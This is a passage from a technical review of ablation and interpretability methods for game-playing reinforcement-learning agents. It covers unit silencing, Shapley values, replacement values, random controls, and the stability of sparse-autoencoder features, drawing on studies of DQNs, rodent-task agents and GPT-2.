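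Two studies from the same laboratory come closer to expected reward, the quantity a DQN estimates. In *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* (Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues, 2022), agents and mice were given the same task of moving an object to the centre of a square arena. The agents learned by an actor-critic method (A2C), which outputs a policy and a state value but no Q-values. A unit counted as a value unit if its activity across the arena correlated with the value of each position more than chance would explain. It counted as a policy unit if its preferred direction of movement matched the agent's usual movements where the unit was most active.

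After training, Suhaimi and colleagues set 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the value units to zero, and did the same with the policy units. Performance got worse as they silenced more units of either kind. They don't report silencing an equal number of other units, so the amount of damage alone could explain the decline. They also picked this network design from 1,620 candidates partly because it had many value and policy units, so silencing all of either kind may remove an unusually large part of the network.

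Using light to suppress the posterior parietal cortex in mice, where cells of both kinds were common, reduced the rate of correct trials to 77% of normal. Suppressing two other regions left it at 100% and 94%. Those regions are a good control for the general effects of suppression, and the experiment shows that the posterior parietal cortex matters for the task. But the light silenced cells across the whole region whatever they responded to, so the experiment doesn't show whether the value cells in particular matter.

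Makino (2022), in *Arithmetic value representation for hierarchical behavior composition*, supplied the missing comparison for artificial agents. The agents used SAC, an actor-critic method. The critic is a Q-network with three hidden layers of 256 ReLU units. Unlike a DQN, it takes both a state and a proposed action as input and outputs a single Q-value. The agents first learned two subtasks separately: moving to the centre of an arena and "licking" for a reward. They then had to combine them by moving to the bottom edge and licking there. Makino averaged the two trained Q-functions to give the agents a head start on the combined task. In six agents, he then zeroed some of the units whose activity had tracked the subtasks' Q-values.

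| Units set to zero | Share of all units (movement, licking) | Learning of the combined task |
|---|---|---|
| All that represent the subtasks' Q-values | 11.3%, 14.0% | Slower than with the control removal (p < 0.001) |
| Half of them | 5.8%, 7.1% | Slower than with the control removal (p = 0.006) |
| Other units, as many as in the first row | Same as in the first row | No detectable difference from an intact network (p = 0.83) |

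The last row is important because removing units does harm in two ways. The network loses whatever the units represented, and the later layers receive weaker and less familiar input. Only the first is relevant to the labels. If removing 80 labelled units cut a score from 20 to 8 and removing 80 others cut it to 9, the labels would explain almost none of the loss. Makino's second row separates the two effects better than the first. Removing half of the labelled units slowed learning, while removing about twice as many unlabelled ones did not, so the amount of damage can't explain the difference.

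The control has a weakness because it matches only the number of units. A unit that tracks Q-values must be active, but the control group may include units that rarely activate, and setting those to zero has little effect. Suhaimi and colleagues found that more and more of their agents' units became inactive during training. If that also happened in Makino's critics, the control removed less activity than the row suggests. A better control would use units whose average outputs and outgoing weights are similar to those of the units that track Q-values. It would also use several random groups, since the results of Meyes and colleagues show that removing one group of 20 units can be harmless even when another group of 20 is indispensable.

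Makino also measured learning, not how well a trained agent plays. Because weight updates scale with activation, a unit held at zero can't take part in new learning. An agent might therefore need a unit to learn a new task but not to perform an old one. His result is still the best evidence in this group that selective units matter, and it comes from a network that estimates Q-values. However, the units' selectivity did not stay fixed as the agents mastered the combined task. The representations of movement and licking started out in separate subnetworks and gradually spread over both.

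### Reading the decision or making it

A unit that tracks the Q-values may play no part in choosing actions. In Makino's agents, the actor chooses an action and the critic estimates its value. The critic receives the proposed action as an input, so a critic unit that responds most strongly to leftward movement may just be reflecting the actor's choice. The critic influences behaviour by training the actor, so silencing critic units can show that they help the agent learn, but not that they choose its next action.

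Suhaimi and colleagues showed how much a label can depend on behaviour by forcing trained agents to move at random, whatever the policy network's output. Almost all policy units lost their label, while the number of value units fell only moderately. The weights had not changed, so in any given state each unit still had the same effect on the output. Only the movements that the experimenters compared with the units were different. The label "policy unit" described a match between a unit and the agent's behaviour, so a unit could lose the label without any change in what it did.

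In a DQN, the same network estimates the values and determines the choice of action. Its hidden units are computed before the Q-values, so they can't depend on the Q-values of the current frame, but they can respond to the same things that determine them. In *Pong*, the Q-value of "up" should rise with the height of the ball above the paddle. Any unit that responds to this height will correlate with the Q-value, even if its outgoing weights are the same for every action and other units therefore determine the choice.

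A DQN's units can also respond to the effects of the agent's earlier actions. The original DQN takes four frames as input, which show how recent actions have moved the paddle. Since the agent often repeats an action, a unit that detects upward paddle movement will tend to activate just before the agent presses "up" again. An experimenter could distinguish this unit from one that favours "up" because of the ball's position by showing the network frames in which the paddle is moving up but the ball is now below it. Only the unit that detects paddle movement should still activate.

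### When selectivity goes with damage

The readout of a DQN helps to explain why these studies disagree. Suppose an experimenter holds unit $i$ of the last hidden layer at its average output $\bar h_i$. On frame $s$, the gap between the Q-values of actions $a$ and $b$ then changes by

$$-(w_{ai}-w_{bi})\,(h_i(s)-\bar h_i)$$

Selectivity concerns only the second factor, how the unit's output varies from frame to frame. The first factor depends on the unit's outgoing weights, so selectivity can correlate with importance only if training also gives selective units unequal weights for the two actions.

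The result also depends on which frames the experimenter counts. Suppose two units each have weights for "left" and "right" that differ by 1. The first outputs 4 on the 1% of frames with an edible ghost to the left, and 0 otherwise. The second outputs 1 on half of all frames, and 0 otherwise. Holding the first at its average of 0.04 shifts the gap between "left" and "right" by 3.96 on the ghost frames and 0.04 elsewhere, or about 0.08 on average. Holding the second at its average of 0.5 shifts the gap by 0.5 on every frame. On average, the less selective unit looks six times as important, although the selective one has eight times the effect on the ghost frames. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with overall accuracy. Counting specific mistakes is likely to reveal what selective units do, whereas a game's total score is likely to make them look unimportant. The CoinRun experiment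 counted specific mistakes, so it could show that the damage was specific to buzzsaws.

Selective units also look more important when an experimenter removes all the units with the same label, as Makino did, than when each removal leaves copies in place. A null result from removing a single unit is therefore weak evidence against its label. Conversely, when an experimenter removes a very large group, the damage may come from the number of units lost rather than from what their label describes. This is a risk in the rodent's policy layer and in the agents of Suhaimi and colleagues.

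In the virtual rodent, both silencing and stimulating units had clearer effects on movement in the later layers. If the same is true of DQNs, labels in the last hidden layer are the most likely to predict what a unit does. They are also the easiest to check, because the outgoing weights show directly how a unit affects each action's estimated value. A selective channel in the first convolutional layer of a *Ms. Pac-Man* network may detect ghosts just as reliably, but its effect on the choice of action depends on how the later layers use its output.

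## Which ablation tests tell the views apart

In the last hidden layer of a DQN, an experimenter can calculate the effect of an ablation without playing a game. Replacing the output $h_i$ of unit $i$ by a value $c$ changes the Q-value of action $a$ by

$$\Delta Q_a=-w_{ai}\,(h_i-c)$$

The agent may still choose the same action after the ablation. Suppose the intact network ranks action $a$ first and $b$ second. The ablation reduces $a$'s lead over $b$ by $(w_{ai}-w_{bi})(h_i-c)$, and $b$ overtakes $a$ only if this reduction exceeds the lead. (A third action can also win if the ablation raises its value enough relative to the other two.) A reduction of 0.5 changes the choice if the lead is 0.3, but not if it is 3. The number of changed actions therefore depends on how close the decisions were, as well as on what the unit contributed.

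### Three networks that make the same choice

Three hypothetical networks each have a layer of ten units. On one frame, the evidence in that layer gives "right" a Q-value of 2 in every network, and a constant gives "left" a Q-value of 1, so all three agents go right. The networks differ only in how the ten units represent the evidence.

- In the *local* network, one unit outputs 2, with a weight of 1 on "right". The other nine output 0.
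- In the *distributed* network, all ten units output 0.2, each with a weight of 1 on "right".
- In the *redundant* network, two units are copies that output 1 each. They feed a later unit that adds them up but saturates at 1, and this later unit has a weight of 2 on "right". The other eight units output 0.

A single ReLU has no upper limit, but a DQN can get the same result from a unit that turns on when evidence is missing. If the copies output $u_1$ and $u_2$, let $r=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-u_1-u_2)$ and $Q_{\text{right}}=2-2r$. Then $r$ is 0 when either copy outputs 1, and is 1 only when both output 0.

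Setting the active unit of the local network to zero lowers $Q_{\text{right}}$ from 2 to 0, and the agent goes left. In the distributed network, removing one unit lowers it only to 1.8. Removing five leaves a tie at 1, so six must be removed before the agent goes left. In the redundant network, removing either copy alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers $Q_{\text{right}}$ to 0.

| Test | Local | Distributed | Redundant |
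|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one unit | One of the ten changes the choice | None does | None does |
| Remove a pair | 9 of the 45 pairs change it | None does | 1 of the 45 does |
| Remove six units at random | 60% of groups change it | All groups do | 33% of groups do |
| Keep one unit, remove the other nine | One unit is enough | None is | Either copy is enough |

Removing units one at a time and recording only the action doesn't distinguish the distributed network from the redundant one. Recording the Q-values does, since they fall by 0.2 in the distributed network and not at all in the redundant one, but you have to remove pairs to tell the redundant network's two copies from its eight idle units. In a real network, a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, which is manageable on stored frames. But if a unit has two copies instead of one, removing pairs won't reveal them, and there are over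 22 million triples. It would make sense to start with units whose activations rise and fall together.

The keep-one test needs only ten runs, and combined with the remove-one test it identifies all three networks. The tests work this well only because the rest of the network is so simple.

The row for groups of six shows why averages can mislead. Removing six random units has an average effect of 1.2 in both the local and the distributed network. In the local network the effect is either 2 or 0, while in the distributed network it is always 1.2. Meyes and colleagues, who removed between 5% and 90% of a layer in their control agents, report that the return fell on average in proportion to the number of units removed. Local and distributed codes can both produce that average, so the spread between groups of equal size is more informative. When the researchers removed 30% of the first layer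 in the two swing-up tasks, most groups lowered the return, some made little difference, and a few raised it. So the units in that layer were not interchangeable, although returns measure the effect of removing units less directly than outputs do.

### Dividing the credit between copies

Neither copy in the redundant network matters alone, yet together they carry everything. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit between them. Start with all units removed, put them back in random order, and record how much each raises the result when it returns. The average over all orders is the unit's Shapley value:

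$$\gamma_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_R\big[v(S_R\cup\{i\})-v(S_R)\big]$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $R$ in which the units can be restored, and $S_R$ is the set of units restored before $i$. For any set of units $S$, $v(S)$ is the quantity of interest, such as $Q_{\text{right}}$, when only the units in $S$ are present.

Whichever copy is restored first raises $Q_{\text{right}}$ from 0 to 2, and the other then adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1. In the local network, one unit has a value of 2 and the rest have 0. In the distributed network, every unit has a value of 0.2. The values add up to 2 in all three networks.

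A value of 1 for each of two units doesn't prove that they are copies, because two independent units that each add 1 would have the same values. To distinguish these cases, one can compare the pair with its members:

$$I_{ij}=\gamma_{(ij)}-\gamma_{i\,|\,j\text{ removed}}-\gamma_{j\,|\,i\text{ removed}}$$

Here $\gamma_{(ij)}$ is the Shapley value of the pair treated as one unit. The interaction is $2-2-2=-2$ for the copies and $2-1-1=0$ for two independent units. If a later unit activates only when both are active, the interaction is $2-0-0=+2$. In that last case, single ablations overstate each unit's contribution, because removing either one loses the full 2.

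### Lesions in a *Space Invaders* player

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) ablated parts of a network that plays *Space Invaders*, both singly and jointly. An evolutionary algorithm chose the network's wiring and weights. It has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve of the neurons receive a compressed version of two frames, and six represent the possible actions. The network plays rather badly, scoring 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,976 for a DQN.

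They first removed each neuron and each connection one at a time, running 8,192 games for each lesion. Two input neurons were important, most neurons had a negligible effect, and removing either of two others improved the score. Neuron 0, which stands for "no action", seemed unimportant when removed. But cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, even though removing the whole neuron also removes that connection.

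This happens because the actions compete with each other. Input neuron −4 excites neuron 0, while neuron 0's self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, "no action" wins too often and the agent stands still. Cutting the input from neuron −4 as well restores the score. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, because a second lesion reverses the damage from the first. An experimenter who cut only one connection at a time would find that the input from neuron −4 makes almost no difference, and would miss why the self-connection matters.

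Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values for the joint lesions from 1,000 random orders, which covered about 70,000 different combinations. Neuron 0 now came first, and neuron −4 had a negative value, meaning it lowered the score on average. The self-connection and the input from neuron −4 also had the strongest positive interaction. The conflict between the harmful input and the inhibition that counters it explains the values of these two connections better than it explains the rank of neuron 0, because removing the neuron removes both.

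Fakhar and Hilgetag's conclusion that single lesions can miss important parts seems right, but it is less clear that Shapley values give the true ranking. Units are restored in random order, so on average half of the others are still missing when a given unit returns. Its value therefore largely reflects what it does in badly damaged networks. A unit that only corrects errors caused by other lesions would get a positive value, even though it does nothing in normal play. Fakhar and Hilgetag say that the value measures how much an element contributes, not what it computes.

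Actions compete in a DQN, even though it has no self-connections, because the agent takes only the action with the largest Q-value. Suppose one unit adds 3 to the Q-value of "stay" whenever the screen is crowded, and another subtracts 3 on the same frames. Removing the second unit makes the agent stand still, so someone might label that unit "keeps the agent moving in a crowd", but removing both units changes nothing. The additive readout is enough to produce this paradoxical effect.

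*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same laboratory, compared a unit's activity with its contribution at each moment. Its first test used 30 sine waves as inputs to one artificial neuron. When the neuron only added them up, each wave's contribution over time, measured by its Shapley value, was the wave itself. Passing the sum through a nonlinear function distorted each contribution in a way that depended on the other waves.

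They then analysed a recurrent network of 36 units that had learned to continue a chaotic sequence of numbers. One unit's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was large. Across the units, the correlation between activity and contribution ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Readout weights explained part of this. The unit with the largest weight varied little in activity but a lot in contribution, while the unit with the smallest weight varied a lot in activity but little in contribution. The same applies to the last layer of a DQN, where a unit's contribution is $w_{ai}h_i$. Some of the mismatch may also arise because the recurrent network runs on its own earlier outputs, so each lesion changes what the remaining units receive later.

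### Removing a direction

Supporters of learned features would object that all these tests cut the layer along its units. An experimenter can also remove a direction $v$ from the activations. If $v$ has length 1 and $w$ contains the weights on "right", this lowers $Q_{\text{right}}$ by

$$(v\cdot h)(w\cdot v)$$

For any ten perpendicular directions in a layer of ten units, these losses add up to $w\cdot h$, which is 2 in both the local and the distributed network. The loss from removing one random direction therefore averages $2/10=0.2$ in both. The loss from removing the best single unit is 2 in the local network and 0.2 in the distributed one. Dividing this by the average loss for a random direction gives 10 for the local network and 1 for the distributed one, so the ratio distinguishes the two networks, although removing random directions alone can't.

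In general, the ratio is the number of units times the largest unit's share of the total. For a layer of 512 units, it ranges from 1, if all contribute equally, to 512, if one unit contributes everything. The ratio can be misleading when units' contributions have opposite signs. If one of ten units contributes 5, another −4, and the rest 1 between them, the total is still 2 and the ratio is $5/0.2=25$, but no unit determines the decision alone. In the redundant network, the ratio is 0 because removing either copy changes nothing, and only about 1.5% of random directions have any effect.

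In the distributed network, the best direction to ablate is an equal mixture of all ten units. It carries the whole 2, and removing it makes the agent go left. Removing an equal mixture of the two copies has the same effect in the redundant network. Ablating one direction can therefore remove a whole group of units at once, including copies that ablating single units would miss.

In the last hidden layer, though, there is always a direction that controls the choice between two actions. Let $d$ be the weights on "right" minus the weights on "left". If we remove $d$ from the activations, the choice between "left" and "right" depends only on the output biases. This is true of any network, even one with random weights, so finding such a direction is not evidence for features in this layer.

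The feature view must also predict that the direction can be found without looking at the readout, and that removing it affects only frames that contain the property, as with the buzzsaw direction in CoinRun. The effect should also stay about the same when other things on the screen change. If removing "ghost on the left" lowers the lead of "right" by 1 when the corridor is empty, it should lower it by about 1 when there is also a power pellet nearby. An effect that appeared, vanished or reversed depending on the rest of the screen would favour the stronger distributed view, on which no direction has a fixed role. Testing whether the effect stays the same requires an earlier layer, because the last layer adds up its contributions however the network encodes information.

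### A *Donkey Kong* transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017) show in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* that a label can be wrong even when the damage is limited to one task. They simulated the processor of an early Atari console, which has 3,510 transistors and which engineers understand completely. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the machine could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

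Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to follow the usual logic and call some of these "*Donkey Kong* transistors", because the transistors implement simple operations, such as adding two binary digits. One game happens to need a particular operation, and a different game might need it too.

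The analogy is loose, because engineers designed the processor rather than training it. The test was also coarse, since it recorded only whether a game started. But the same error could easily occur with a DQN. Suppose removing a unit makes a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent run into ghosts but doesn't affect its dot-eating. The unit might detect ghosts, or it might detect movement towards the player, which only ghosts happen to show in that game. To tell which, an experimenter needs frames where one is present without the other, such as a nearby ghost moving away. Jonas and Kording similarly suggest having the processor repeat a single operation and looking for the lesions that disrupt it.

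### What to put in the unit's place

The formula for $\Delta Q_a$ also depends on $c$. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists the common choices as zero, the unit's mean output, its output on another randomly chosen input, and its mean over counterfactual inputs chosen for the task. Most of the debate about them concerns language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since nothing makes it a neutral value for the network. According to *Circuit Breaking* (2023), zero can even act as a strong signal where it is an unusual value. The mean arguably imitates missing information better, because it is the best general guess when the unit's actual output is unknown. The same paper notes that other researchers prefer random samples, because holding parts at their means can also put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

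Zero is less arbitrary in a DQN, because a ReLU unit outputs zero whenever it is off. If a unit is off on most frames, zero and its mean are nearly the same, but the choice between them matters for a unit that is always on. Suppose such a unit's output varies between 5 and 6 with a mean of 5.5, and its weight for the leading action is 0.4 higher than its weight for the runner-up. On a frame where the unit outputs 6, setting it to zero reduces the lead by 2.4, while setting it to its mean reduces the lead by 0.2. The difference of 2.2 is a constant that could equally well be part of the network's bias. A label describes the information in the unit's variation, so the relevant effect is the 0.2 reduction from setting the unit to its mean.

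Mean replacement can also move the errors to other frames. Suppose the evidence for "right" is present on three frames out of four, so the local network's unit has a mean of 1.5. Holding the unit there keeps $Q_{\text{right}}$ above the 1 for "left", so the agent still goes right on frames with the evidence. On the remaining quarter of frames, $Q_{\text{right}}$ rises from 0 to 1.5, and the agent wrongly goes right. In the redundant network, each copy has a mean of 0.75. Holding both copies there gives a sum of 1.5, which saturates the later unit on every frame. The test has to include frames without the evidence, because testing only frames with it would make these units look unnecessary in both networks.

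In the last layer, resampling a unit's value from other frames changes the Q-values by the same amount on average as replacing it with the mean, because the formula is linear in $c$, but the agent's actions can still differ. Resampling the local network's unit gives 0 a quarter of the time, and the agent then goes left despite the evidence. When an experimenter resamples several units at once, the values should all come from the same other frame. Otherwise one copy may be on while the other is off, which never happens in the intact network.

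Keep-only tests are especially sensitive to replacement values because they replace nearly everything. In a language-model experiment from *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), keeping one set of components and replacing all others preserved 33% of the model's predictions when the replacement values were zeros, but only 3% when they were resampled. The figure is higher with zeros because zeroing deletes components outside the kept set that work against the prediction.

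The distributed network would show the same artefact if the 1 for "left" came from an eleventh unit instead of a constant. Keeping one of the original ten units and zeroing all the others, including the eleventh, would make $Q_{\text{right}}$ 0.2 and $Q_{\text{left}}$ 0. The agent would then go right, so each of the ten units would look sufficient on its own. One remedy is to replace only the units suspected of carrying the property. Norton's keep-only masks instead avoid the problem by zeroing only units that are already almost inactive.

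### Random groups as a control

Any test of a labelled group needs a control like that of Makino, who also silenced an equal number of unlabelled units. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) usefully takes its random control neurons from the same layers. It reports that zeroing the top 20% of its "value neurons" in earlier layers disturbed certain later neurons more than zeroing a random 20% did. A fifth of the neurons is a lot, though the paper calls it a small subset, so the result is weak evidence about any single neuron.

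In the local network, a single random control pair has a 20% chance of containing the active unit, and ablating the pair would then do as much damage as ablating the labelled unit. It would be better to ablate perhaps 1,000 random groups and see where the labelled group ranks among them by damage. If only ten do more damage, the labelled units matter more than most.

When random units in the last layer are matched to the labelled ones on mean output and outgoing weights, the two groups contribute nearly equally to each Q-value on average. If removing the labelled group still does more damage on the frames that fit its label, the difference must come from when its units are active, which is what the label describes. This result can't distinguish the local network from the redundant one, because removing all the copies at once hides that there were copies.

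### An ablated agent sees different frames

Ablating a unit in a game-playing agent can change the agent's later inputs, whereas an image classifier gets the same test pictures before and after an ablation. One changed move leads to a different next frame, and after a few seconds the ablated agent may be somewhere the intact one never goes. A fall in the score therefore reflects both the loss of the unit's own contribution and the effects of unfamiliar situations.

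If an ablated agent chooses the intact agent's action on 99% of frames, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 decisions without a deviation. In a game where one wrong action is fatal, its score could collapse even though its actions almost always match the intact agent's. In *Pong*, by contrast, the paddle can move freely while the ball is moving away, so half of the actions could change without the agent losing a point.

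An experimenter should therefore report three numbers separately.

| Measure | Frames used | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in Q-values | Recorded from the intact agent's games | All actions may rise or fall together, without affecting the choice |
| Share of actions that stay the same | The same recorded frames | Some decisions are very close, and some actions are equally good |
| Score | The ablated agent's own games | An early mistake leads to frames that the network handles badly anyway |

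Most of the experiments on agents report either performance or effects on preferences, but not both. Meyes and colleagues measured the return that damaged agents earned in their own episodes, and Fakhar and Hilgetag used the game score. DuPlessie's feature ablations give effects on preferences but no scores.

Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, studied a policy network that guides a robot in moving a metal loop along a wire without touching it. They divided the network's second-to-last layer into ten groups of units, zeroed one group at a time, and compared the movements the network chose for the same 24 images. Removing a group pushed the output in one direction regardless of the image, and no single removal stopped the network from producing a movement. When they retrained the network from scratch five times, groups with similar effects appeared again, which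 they take as a sign that functions are localised.

Using the same images avoids the problem of changed situations, but setting the groups to zero creates another problem. Removing a steady output, like that of the unit that varied between 5 and 6, would be expected to cause the same shift for every image, so such a shift needn't involve any information about the wire. Holding each group at its mean instead would have shown how much of the effect depended on the image.

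Some behaviours exist only while the agent is moving. In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) studied how a simulated four-legged robot, controlled by a recurrent policy network trained with PPO, recovers from a sideways push. They held chosen neurons at their average activity over a walking cycle and pushed the robot for 80 milliseconds, usually with a force of 3.5 times its body weight, just as its left front and right hind feet landed. Then they counted how often it recovered. The timing of the push makes the robot's posture similar from trial to trial, but the ablation starts at the beginning of each trial and may already have changed the robot's gait by the time of the push.

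Atari games allow a better test because an emulator can save a game and restart it from exactly the same point. An experimenter could ablate a unit for a single decision, restore the unit, and let the intact network play on. Any lasting difference in the score comes from that one decision. Another run could ablate the unit for 100 frames before restoring it. If the intact network also does badly from there, the damage is partly due to the game state the agent had reached.

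### Predictions for each test

The table applies when a property, such as a dangerous ghost on the left, affects the agent's choice and the experimenter uses recorded frames with and without that property. "Loss" means the reduction in the preferred action's lead. Where the weaker and stronger versions of the distributed view disagree, the table gives both predictions.

| Test | Single units | Learned features | Distributed representation |
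|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the best single unit | Large loss on frames the label describes, or none if the unit has copies | Partial loss, often on unrelated frames too | Small loss on many kinds of frames |
| Remove pairs and larger groups | Sudden loss once the last copy is gone | Loss grows with the units' shares in the feature | Gradual loss, with no pair standing out |
| Among the units that carry the property, keep only the best | Choice survives | Choice usually changes | Choice changes |
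| Divide the loss from the best unit by that from a random direction | Near the number of units, or near 0 with copies | In between, depending on how many units the feature combines | Near 1 |
| Remove the labelled direction | Same loss as removing the labelled unit and its copies | Large loss, only on frames with the property, and similar whatever else is on screen | Weaker view: as for features. Stronger view: loss changes with the rest of the screen |
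| Compare labelled units with matched random groups | Labelled units do far more damage | Labelled units do somewhat more damage | Little difference |
| Measure interactions between parts | Near zero, but strongly negative between copies | Near zero between features | Weaker view: near zero. Stronger view: large among many units |

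## Whether features belong to the network or to the autoencoder

An experimenter who wants to ablate a learned feature needs an autoencoder to find its direction, and a second autoencoder trained on the same layer may find different directions. Unit 12 of a *Ms. Pac-Man* network, by contrast, is the same unit for every researcher, whether or not its label is accurate. If features change with the autoencoder's size, settings or random starting weights, they may describe the autoencoder as much as the network. The evidence on whether they do comes almost entirely from language models and from toy networks whose true features are known. None of it comes from a DQN, so researchers would have to repeat each experiment on a DQN before relying on its result for that kind of network.

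### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues asked whether the features of language models are unique, complete and atomic (not made of smaller features). They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. They then added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error.

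Some entries of the larger dictionary pointed in new directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every entry of the smaller one (1 means the same direction, 0 a perpendicular one). Adding these entries to the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error, so they represented information it lacked. The dictionary with 1,536 entries had 657 such entries relative to the one with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Most of the larger dictionary's other entries duplicated what the smaller one already represented, often in finer detail.

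Larger dictionaries also merge features. Suppose a ghost can be dangerous or edible, and can be on any of four sides of the player. A small dictionary might have two entries for the kind of ghost and four for the side, and use two entries per ghost. A larger one might have eight entries, one for each combination, and use only one per ghost. Since TopK limits how many entries can be active at once, the merged entry leaves room for another. Training can therefore favour merged entries even if the network treats the two properties separately.

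Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries to see whether the entries were made of smaller parts. This second autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 parts. An entry for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, German and several others. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many entries may contain something the parts don't capture.

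In the last hidden layer of a DQN, the readout limits which of the two ghost dictionaries can be right. Say that the kind of ghost contributes $D$ (dangerous) or $E$ (edible) to the lead of "left" over "right", and its side contributes $L$ or $R$. The player should flee dangerous ghosts and chase edible ones, so the network needs

$$D+L<0,\qquad E+R<0,\qquad D+R>0,\qquad E+L>0$$

The first two conditions make $D+E+L+R$ negative and the last two make it positive. Adding a constant to all four doesn't remove this contradiction. A network that plays well must therefore represent the combinations in this layer, so merged dictionary entries would be correct here. Separate entries might be correct in an earlier layer. Training dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 entries on both layers of one DQN would show whether the features split and merge as they do in GPT-2.

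### Different random starts

Dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Both had 32,768 entries and received the same activations, in the same order, from Pythia 160M, a small language model. They paired the entries one to one to maximize average similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and in a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 were. Across nine random starts on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear labels, so a clear label doesn't show that another training run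 will find the same feature.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that researchers can measure consistency and improve it. Their measure, the average similarity of the paired features, reached about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the average would be about 0.80 if 70% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest only 0.40.

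They also give a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Two dictionaries must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their entries, under three conditions: both rebuild the activations exactly from $k$ entries, no two selections of $k$ entries give the same activations, and the data contain enough different combinations. For a dictionary of $n$ entries, a sufficient number of examples is

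$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

For a synthetic test with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 examples. A TopK autoencoder needed only 50,000 to match the true features with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an older type. But Song and colleagues had given the autoencoder the correct dictionary size and $k$, which nobody knows in advance for a DQN. With the 2,048 entries and $k=50$ that DuPlessie used for *Ms. Pac-Man*, the formula gives more than $10^{200}$ examples. The second condition also fails if the directions all lie in fewer than 100 dimensions, which is possible in a simple game. The theorem shows that uniqueness is possible but does not guarantee it for a DQN.

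Disagreement between dictionaries matters less if it affects only unimportant features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more unstable features to compensate for their weaker and less frequent activity.

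The directions of the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so these features were not just noise. For instance, a DQN might represent a ghost's position in a plane within a layer's activation space. One autoencoder could divide that plane into left–right and up–down, and another into the two diagonals. Both would recover the plane that the network uses, but the choice of axes would come from the autoencoder.

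Match rates also depend on how well the autoencoders are trained. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), dictionaries of 2,048 entries shared 31% of their features at a similarity of 0.9 after training on about 101 million activations. Similar dictionaries trained repeatedly on the same 12,288 activations shared only 0.3%. An Atari agent sees many near-identical frames, so a long recording may contain far fewer distinct activations than frames. Anyone repeating the comparison on a DQN should increase the amount of play until the match rate levels off, then check whether a feature like DuPlessie's 748 returns from new random starts.

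### Wrong features and easy tests

Autoencoders can agree on the wrong features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from five known features, of which two were active on average. They started an autoencoder with the correct dictionary but allowed it only 1.8 active entries on average, and training made the dictionary worse. One feature tended to occur with the other four, and the entries for those four all absorbed part of its direction.

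In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were active at a time. An autoencoder limited to 5 active entries got every dictionary entry wrong to some extent, while one allowed 18 still learned many correctly. With the limit at 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Because the incorrect dictionary had a lower loss, training from several random starts could produce similar mixtures of features each time.

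Properties in a game often occur together. For example, when the player has just eaten a power pellet, the ghosts are edible and the player is next to where the pellet was. Feature 748, for leaving the bottom right corner after eating a pellet, could be a real combination in the network or a mixture that the autoencoder created to stay within its limit of $k$ active features. DuPlessie used the same $k$ for all 24 networks, although the right number might differ between them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the true features. At the right setting, most directions in the dictionary should have almost no overlap with a typical activation vector. Their measure of this overlap was lowest at the true value of 11 in the toy network, and in the language model Gemma-2-2B it indicated the setting that did best at predicting known concepts from a few features.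 One could calculate the same measure for a DQN at values of $k$ from 5 to 100.

The same experiment casts doubt on a standard benchmark, which compares autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given number of active entries. Researchers who relied on this benchmark could reject a method that always found the correct features.

A random baseline raises a similar doubt about other benchmarks. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders whose encoders and decoders stayed frozen at random values. These did about as well as fully trained ones at causal editing and at predicting concepts from a few features. Passing a test that a random autoencoder also passes is no evidence that training has found the network's own features. Learned features may still be meaningful, since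 a stricter test might distinguish them from random ones.

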